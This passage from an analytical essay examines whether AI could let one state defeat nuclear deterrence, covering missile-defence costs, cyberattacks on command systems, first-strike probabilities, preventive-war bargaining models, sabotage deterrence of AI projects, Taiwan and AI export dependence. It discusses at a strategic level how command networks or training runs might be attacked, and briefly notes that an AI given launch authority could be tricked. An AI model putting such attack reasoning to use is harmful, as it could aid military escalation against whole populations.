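If a first strike destroyed most of a rival's arsenal, missile defence would only have to stop the remaining missiles. But it is currently extremely expensive. Winter-Levy says a system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. The defender has less than half an hour to track and destroy the missiles, and decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to deal with them.

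Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country while its rivals' costs stayed the same. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender has the advantage.

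The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold saving. His example also assumes one interceptor for each missile, but interceptors in orbit keep moving round the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. At $100,000 each, these would cost more than $160 million. A fleet of 32,000 could stop about 20 such missiles launched together from one place.

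The tenfold saving is doubtful. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all this work for free, the companies would still pay the remaining 31 to 51 per cent, so their costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

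Pimpale points out that production includes much engineering work. Design and testing can also account for most of a part's price. A sensor that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. The argument is strong for equipment that companies make in small numbers. But a factory that makes tens of thousands of interceptors spreads the design cost over all of them, so AI can save less on each one.

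A rival would also see the defences being built. The Trump administration estimates that building Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. In that time a rival could build more warheads and decoys, or missiles that change course in flight. It could also use weapons that a missile shield does not cover, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. Fearon thinks that Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to the decision to develop it.

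### Attacking the command system

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might blind the satellites and radars that give warning, or prevent a launch order from reaching the crews. AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, but expects AI could help an attacker confuse or delay it.

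The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker would have to enter several protected networks and remain there undetected, and discovery might look like the start of a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the weapons themselves use fairly simple technology and are not connected to a network, so hackers cannot reach them directly. Fearon adds that a cyberattack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

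States can respond by disconnecting more of the system from outside networks and by giving crews printed codes. Some have also prepared for the loss of all communication. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. States could preserve their deterrent by building more systems of this kind or giving more officers the authority to launch, but Goldstein and Salib warn that either step would greatly raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

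### How certain could an attacker be?

Even a very high success rate against each weapon leaves a large risk that at least one survives. Suppose an attacker has 100 targets, and success against one has no effect on success against another. The chance that none survives is the success rate multiplied by itself 100 times:

| Success rate against each target | Chance that none of the 100 survives | Average number of survivors |
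|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Destroying each target also takes several steps. If the attacker has to find, track and hit each of the 100 targets, and each step works 99 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 5 per cent.

Missile defence would improve these odds. With a 99 per cent success rate against each target and a shield that stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles, the chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. But the 90 per cent figure applies only if each target holds one warhead, and Winter-Levy says that a submarine can carry as many as 200. If one submarine survived and fired 100 of them, about ten would get through the same shield.

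The table also assumes that the targets are independent, but one failure could affect them all. If no weapon can launch without an order, disabling the command network stops all 100 at once. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling it, and otherwise has the 37 per cent chance of success in the table. Its overall chance is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.37), or about 94 per cent. This is why command systems matter so much, and why states prepare submarine commanders to act without new orders.

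The attacker can also suffer a common failure. If one computer system locates every submarine, a single mistake about how submarines behave could let them all survive. If the chance of such a mistake is one in ten, the attack's chance of success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however accurate the missiles are.

An attacker would struggle to measure any of these rates. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A navy can practise finding its own submarines, and can follow some of its rival's in peacetime. But no state can practise destroying a rival's whole arsenal within minutes, or test its malware on the rival's real command network, because either could start a war. Simulations depend on what the attacker knows about systems that its rival keeps secret. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president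 that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Nobody could have tested that claim before an attack, and if it were wrong, China could retaliate against American cities.

Some strategists think an attacker need not be nearly certain of preventing all retaliation. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academic specialists reply that either loss would be so terrible that no war aim could justify it. China has about 600 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 99 per cent would leave six. Whether six warheads would deter a leader depends on the leader and the stakes, so technical analysis cannot establish exactly how large an advantage must be to be decisive.

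### Winning wars below the nuclear threshold

Subnuclear dominance would be easier to achieve, because it would not require disabling the rival's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib imagine a country with AGI that deploys millions of combat drones, each flown by an expert AI pilot. If AI and robots also ran its factories, that country might produce conventional weapons much faster than any other.

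Fearon accepts that AI could make armed forces much more effective, but doubts the change would be sudden. Turning even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working force still takes factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree about money and priorities. He also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, since attackers must cross open ground. A nuclear state losing a conventional war could threaten to use its nuclear weapons.

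A threat to use nuclear weapons is credible only when the stakes are high enough. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Washington would not risk a nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

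American hegemony would be seriously weakened if China could win any war short of a nuclear one. American leadership in Asia depends on promises to protect other countries, and those promises would become much less credible. An American lead would make them more credible. Subnuclear dominance could therefore decide who leads the world order even if no state ever achieved a strategic monopoly.

The leader might also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear response. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the weakness of this strategy is that the leader can't easily know where the rival will stop giving way. A government may accept great losses and then react violently to a minor insult.

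### How fast would a lead have to grow?

Most of these countermeasures take time, so the outcome depends largely on whether the leader can turn better AI into weapons before its rivals adapt. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require both an extremely rapid leap in capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up.

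If AI made military research ten times as fast, an American lead of seven months would be worth nearly six years of research at today's pace. Nuclear forces change more slowly than that. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipyards began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. But the attacker would also need time to build new systems. If a missile shield took three years to build and the rival learned of the underlying technology after seven months, the rival would have more than two years to prepare. The attacker would therefore need much faster factories as well as faster research.

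Software is the important exception, because a government could use better AI to analyse the satellite images and sonar recordings it already had, without building anything a rival could see. Winter-Levy thinks this could create a dangerous period when one side's weapons were exposed without its knowledge. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion. They still expect governments to adapt more slowly than the technology advances, since leaders would have to trust the new system and armed forces would have to plan and rehearse.

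Fearon objects that people can imagine endless threats and no defence if they may credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, and this makes Fearon's confidence harder to justify for superintelligence than for AGI, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

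The danger also differs between countries. China has its own AI industry and, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, could probably improve its defences quickly enough to keep an American attack too uncertain to risk. Russia has far more warheads but hardly any advanced AI, so its position could weaken over time. Small arsenals are the most exposed. With 50 independent targets instead of 100, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one has a 61 per cent chance of destroying them all. Alliances offer some protection because treaties such as NATO's could force an attacker to deal with several countries' arsenals at once, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*.

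### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The monopoly did not stop Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in those years, although some people wanted it to consider doing so. Winter-Levy sees this restraint as evidence that ethics and public opinion can hold back even a state with an enormous advantage.

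The United States probably did have a military advantage over the Soviet Union while only it had nuclear weapons, but the advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. It had nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe. American leaders could never have won quickly and safely, so their decision not to attack is weak evidence of how a government would behave if AI made such a victory possible.

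The end of the American nuclear monopoly offers further evidence about how long a lead might last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, partly because spies had given it the design of the American plutonium bomb. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the evidence. An AI breakthrough might be harder to detect because it would not release such particles.

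Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived too. The Soviet Union needed years to turn stolen designs into a bomb because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen AI model is a file, which a government could start using within days if it had the chips. China has at most a fifth of American compute, so it could run fewer copies and would still be behind in research. But it could protect its nuclear deterrent without matching the American system. It might only need to learn that the United States had found a way to track its submarines, and then change how they operate.

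## Could fear of a power shift cause a war before the shift happens?

A state that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The temptation is greatest when the shift in power is large and sudden, as it might be in an intelligence explosion. Nuclear weapons make all-out war a poor choice even then, but they do less to discourage sabotage, which could grow into a war that neither side planned.

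### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one would later have good reason to break it.

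Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise its rival a generous settlement for ever to avoid an attack now, but there is no world police force to stop it from demanding more once it is stronger. The declining state knows this. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

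Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each period. Both value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, the one after at 0.81, and so on, so the prize is worth 10 in total. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, and the winner keeps the prize for good. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.2 in every period. Fighting now is therefore worth (0.5 − 0.2) × 10, or 3, to the declining state.

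If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state will offer only what its rival could expect from fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 45 per cent, that is 0.25 a period, so waiting is worth up to 1 + (0.9 × 2.5), or 3.25, and there is no war. If its chance falls to 10 per cent, it could no longer gain anything by fighting, and the rising state would not need to offer it anything. Waiting is then worth at most 1, so the declining state does better by fighting now. The rising state would give more to avoid war, but beyond the whole prize in the first period it can only promise later concessions, which it would have no reason to make once its rival was weak.

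| Chance of winning from the next period | Cost of war per period | Fighting now is worth | Waiting is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.6 | −1 | 1 |

Nuclear weapons increase the damage from war. Once that damage exceeds 0.4 a period, the declining state does better to take what it can get now and accept the shift. Above 0.5, fighting at even odds has a negative expected value, so the declining state would rather give up the prize for ever than fight for it.

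The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In this example, with a war cost of 0.2, the declining state gains by attacking if its chance of winning will drop below about 42 per cent in a single period. But if that chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent by five points a period, the declining state never has a reason to attack, because the rising state can concede enough at each step to make up for the next loss.

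Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises this. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two states would save by not fighting. In his version of the preventive war model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings, so it tolerates larger shifts than in the example above. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, only a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift is large enough to cause one.

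A state could still have an incentive to attack a nuclear-armed rival for two reasons. First, a limited attack might not lead to nuclear war. If a nuclear war would do damage of 4 a period, and an attack has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, the expected damage is only 0.2 a period. Second, a weak state's leaders may fear something worse than getting nothing, which is the worst outcome in the example. Suppose they expect a dominant rival to overthrow them, with or without a war, and count that as −1 a period. Fighting at even odds is then better than not fighting if the damage from war is below 0.8.

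The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise that it would not interfere with Austria in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of Russia's growing power made them much more willing to risk a war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

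### How AI could make both problems worse

AI is harder to count than ships or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about which of them is stronger. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

Fearon describes a war that began with a disagreement of this kind. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his own side had about an even chance. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince the Russians just by telling them so, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder. A government with an AI system that could break into enemy command networks would have the same difficulty,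 because a demonstration would show the enemy which flaws to repair.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem the more dangerous of the two. Whether that is right depends on how fast power shifts. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, which is more like the fall of five points a period than the sudden drop to 10 per cent. An intelligence explosion in one country could produce the sudden drop.

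If fear of a power shift can cause a war, policies that lengthen the American lead also give China more reason to attack. Chinese copying of American models and chip sales to China have the opposite effect, because they make a sudden shift less likely. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to a rival. European powers did this when they let a rival take territory to balance their own gains. Washington could in principle share models or chips with Beijing for the same reason, but it would give up its lead to remove a danger that most American politicians think is remote.

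### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes preventing the shift, so that nobody has to trust the winner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to reach superintelligence alone, it would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A state that expected this would not try.

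The attacks escalate in stages, starting with spying to learn what a project is doing. Next comes covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that fails, a state could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then strike the data centre with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that anyone could avoid these attacks by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

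They think this standoff already exists but needs care to stay peaceful. They want governments to explain their steps of escalation to one another, so that a cyberattack is not mistaken for the start of a general war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might carry them out and report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets. The standoff would give both sides time to develop these inspections and a reason to accept them.

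Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, he puts the chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If the attacks came, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that a plan can be more likely to fail than to work even when each step is more likely than not.

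China might not recognise the shift in time. It could miss a sudden breakthrough, and many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence at all. Spies can also learn what a company is building more easily than what the finished system will do. Delaney replies that progress has been fairly steady, and that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would leave time to notice and respond. An explosion lasting weeks might not leave enough time. Sabotage would also become harder if better methods let developers reach the same result with less compute, because a smaller project is harder to spot and could move between sites.

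Red lines are harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and its owner can add a little compute at a time without giving rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. A rival could also begin with small attacks to show what it will not accept. The aircraft comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because a pilot at least knows where the border is, while AI development has no similarly clear line.

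China may be unable to make a threat that is both believable and strong enough to stop an American AI project. Cyberattacks are already common, so China could carry them out without much risk of war, but they may not delay a determined project for long. Missile strikes would delay it longer, but data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so a strike on one might look like an attack on the whole country. American leaders might therefore doubt that China would launch one. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

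MAIM also conflicts with good security because it works best if rivals can spy on and sabotage one another's projects. Delaney suggests that its supporters should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. But *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for companies to protect their models from terrorists, and a company could hardly remain vulnerable to Chinese intelligence while keeping everyone else out.

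Other researchers would rather avoid threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, rather than race or restrict progress. This would help if it convinced Washington that it could survive falling behind for a time, because a state that can recover from a power shift has less reason to fight over it.

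### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. An attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI appears more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly.

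Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think the risk of such a war is low. Politicians have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and an attack on data centres would strike a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

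The country with AGI would be the likelier attacker, partly because it would know that the technology worked, while a country without it would have to act on a forecast. It would also have more to gain from fighting. In the worked example, a state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 10 per cent gains 2 by fighting now, while a state whose chance is about to fall from 90 to 50 per cent gains 3.3. The drop is the same size, but the second state gains more because it would probably win. American hegemony could thus itself become a cause of war if Washington decided to use force to stop China from catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, which fits the finding that such attacks are unlikely even when the attacker is much stronger.

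According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Much depends on what leaders believe about AI, and President Trump has already said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Clark (2025) warns in *Import AI 430* that government advisers who explain how powerful AI may become help politicians prepare for it, but may also persuade them that losing the race would be worse than a war.

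### Why Taiwan is the likeliest flashpoint

If the United States and China fight over AI, the war is most likely to begin in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, and Washington sells it weapons without saying whether it would fight to defend it, so each side has to guess how far the other would go. That was dangerous before AI mattered, but Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

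China could blockade Taiwan to slow American AI without attacking American territory. It would also lose less than the United States, because export controls already deny it many of the best chips made there. But a blockade would work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running. It would hold back later models more than those already in training. A blockade might appeal to a government that feared a long period of American dominance, but it could not stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun.

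Taiwan is also hard to bargain over. Powell shows that negotiations can fail when the thing in dispute is a source of power, because giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939. The Finns doubted that Stalin would stop there, and the refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Control of Taiwan's chip factories would be a much larger concession. Beijing might promise to share their output, but Washington could do little if Beijing later broke that promise. The factories' value to China is easy to exaggerate, though, because they could not run for long without foreign machines, parts and engineers.

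*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more advanced chips in the United States. That would leave American AI less exposed to a war over Taiwan, but it would take years, and Beijing would see its leverage shrinking in the meantime. Beijing could then have to choose between using the threat of a blockade soon and losing it, which is a smaller version of the choice behind preventive war. Expanding American production gradually would be safer than doing it suddenly, for the same reason that gradual shifts in power are safer in Powell's model.

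A war that began for other reasons could still spread to AI infrastructure. Delaney notes that once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres on US soil would seem less outlandish.

### Would a faster race be more dangerous?

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to AGI would put the United States at risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The risk of losing is by itself a weak reason not to race, since a country that doesn't race can also fall behind. It becomes a much stronger reason if American racing provokes China into racing when it otherwise wouldn't. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen, because they see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

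A race could lead to war in several ways. Each side would adopt military AI sooner, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to. The AI could misread a situation that a person would understand, or an enemy could trick it. Even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make a government quicker to fire.

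Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States race to build superintelligence, partly for safety. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would let the United States gain that lead without attacking. The objection is serious because the plan needs a large lead, and a large lead that appears suddenly makes a preventive attack attractive.

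In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues the opposite, that faster development could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Each state then assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the others. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quick and visible move to AGI would shorten that period.

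Kreps also expects AGI to help governments manage crises. It could simulate how a blockade or a set of sanctions would affect each country, and warn leaders how a rival might interpret their next step. She proposes that governments and companies build their own systems, rather than rely on a single one under the United Nations, and agree on common ways to test them and report the results, so that rivals work from similar forecasts.

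Her argument addresses private information but not the commitment problem. Two governments could fully agree about the coming shift, and the one losing power would still have reason to fight if the shift were large and sudden. Under Powell's condition, a faster shift strengthens that reason. The early Cold War is also an awkward precedent for her argument, because the crises she lists happened after the atomic bomb had been built.

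Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. The editors ask whether competition would also make developers less open. Outsiders already cannot see the leading companies' unreleased models. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers Kreps and Brundage describe.

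### Promising not to use an advantage

The political scientist Karl Mueller, also in that collection, lists three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI programme: protect the programme so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker. It is hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

Patell and Guest argue for reassurance through a strategy they call restraint. The United States would commit not to threaten the survival of rival states, even if AI made it easy to do so. They defend this as a way to protect Americans from a destructive war rather than as a favour to China, and they note that during the Cold War Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

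A state can make such a promise believable by sending costly signals, which a state with aggressive aims would be less willing to send. For example, a president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage their own country's reputation. This method, which Patell and Guest call "tying hands", has two weaknesses.

The first is that a damaged reputation harms a country because it needs allies and trading partners, and a country that dominated the world would need them less. An aggressive government could therefore make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if they gained from it.

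Leaders and their aims change too. A signal of the current government's intentions reveals little about the next government's, and even the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. China could therefore believe that an American promise was sincere and still reasonably doubt that it would last.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower its rivals even if it later wanted to. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how their models behave. Delaney describes a stricter version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without the same rule. This would also bind later leaders, but China would have to verify that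 every important American model had the rule and that nobody could remove it by retraining. No government can verify that today, and Washington may not want to limit itself so tightly.

The American government would also have to make promises on behalf of companies it does not own. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power, so a promise that covered only the armed forces would not reassure them much.

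Restraint is more practical if China is not certain of the worst. Beijing may doubt that AI can make any country dominant, that the United States is about to reach that point, or that it would use its power to destroy the Chinese state. Suppose China's leaders think each of these is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then about 34 per cent. In the worked example, when war costs 0.2 a period, a state should attack if it thinks the sudden fall to 10 per cent is more than about 26 per cent likely. If American measures reduced the last estimate from 70 to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall below 25 per cent, and waiting would be better. Leaders who feared for their own survival would need more reassurance.

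## Does AI bind other countries to Washington or drive them away?

Most countries that want the best AI buy it from the United States, and so far this has tied them more closely to Washington. Many of their governments now see this dependence as a danger. They are funding alternatives at home and trying free Chinese models, but hardly any have stopped buying American chips or cloud services.

### How dependence becomes influence

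The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the companies that run it and officials who know how to use that authority. The panopticon and chokepoint effects that Drezner describes come from this theory.

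How much an AI cut-off harms a country depends on what the country buys. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) points out that nobody can stockpile AI like oil or weapons, because every query to a frontier system runs on the supplier's computers.

| What a country uses | What the supplier's government can do | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model or cloud service over the internet | Order the company to stop serving it | At once |
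| A closed model in a data centre at home | Stop the updates | Within months, as newer versions appear |
| Imported chips | Refuse licences for new ones | Over some years, as the old chips fail or fall behind |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Stop the release of later versions | Within months, but the old copy keeps working |

Washington has already granted access to American technology, attached conditions to it and taken it away. In November 2026 it agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. In December 2025 it reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food safety standards. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

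Under the chip rule of 19 November, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires licences in Malaysia and four other countries but exempts qualifying American companies, so companies that Washington can give orders to will probably own more of those countries' compute.

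Farrell and Newman warn that countries subjected to coercion learn to build alternatives and to use chokepoints of their own. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell writes that Washington once believed its control of advanced chips could secure long-term dominance. That belief assumed that AGI was near and that whoever reached it first would probably win, in which case it hardly mattered that the chip controls used up American leverage over China. Farrell doubted that AGI was near. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the strategy looks more promising than it did, but it still works only if the United States keeps its lead.

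As the theory predicts, China has learned from American export controls. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* explains that Beijing modelled its rules on the American ones that stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling their most advanced machines to Chinese customers. In October 2025 Beijing claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent of controlled Chinese rare earths by value, its first detailed rules of this kind, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). A month later Beijing suspended these rules for a year as part of a trade truce, and Washington suspended a new export rule of its own.

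Threats affect allies more slowly, by raising the value of a substitute for American AI. Suppose an economy of €18 trillion, about the size of the European Union's, would lose 2 per cent of its output, or €360 billion, if it went without American AI for a year. If its leaders put the chance of this at 2 per cent a year, a perfect substitute is worth up to €7.2 billion a year to them as insurance. If a few episodes of coercion raise their estimate to 10 per cent, that value rises to as much as €36 billion. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how threats that win small concessions can create the market for a rival product.

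### Could most countries fall behind?

Winter-Levy and Leicht think that AI could leave most countries behind for good. The United States and China already have most of the world's top researchers and compute, and that compute produces better models, which attract more users, whose payments buy more compute. In earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could catch up by gradually adopting new inventions, but Winter-Levy and Leicht doubt that this will work again.

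They are mainly concerned with middle powers, states such as France, India and Britain that have large economies but cannot build frontier AI systems alone. Such a country can lose access to these systems because of a decision in Washington or Beijing. It will suffer job losses and AI-assisted crime whether or not it shares in the profits. It may also find defence harder than attack, because a criminal may need only a second-rate model while protecting a hospital or power grid may take the best one.

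Chatham House, a research institute in London, expects the market to become more level. It argues that more governments will pay a "sovereignty premium", choosing a costlier or less advanced product because they trust the supplier. Military spending could also help smaller countries develop AI industries, as it has in Israel and South Korea. But Chatham House's forecast covers a short period and leaves out AGI, so it does not address the fear that the leaders' advantages will compound. Ding's theory answers that fear better, because it implies that a poor country with a free model and trained staff can gain a great deal without inventing anything.

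The two sides disagree mainly about how much a lag of several months matters, as Winter-Levy and Leicht accept. A model that is half a year old is nearly as useful as the newest for translating documents or answering customers, but it may not be for security, as Kimi K3's poor results in the government hacking tests suggest. The optimists therefore have a stronger case about incomes than about defence. Even their case about incomes depends on progress staying fairly steady and Chinese companies continuing to publish their models.

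### Buying American systems

The United States wants other countries to buy whole AI systems from American companies. President Trump set up an export programme for this by executive order in July 2025. It is now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration refers to all AI as "Super Intelligence". Each group of companies applying had to offer everything from hardware and data preparation to models, security and applications. Officials had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as they expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

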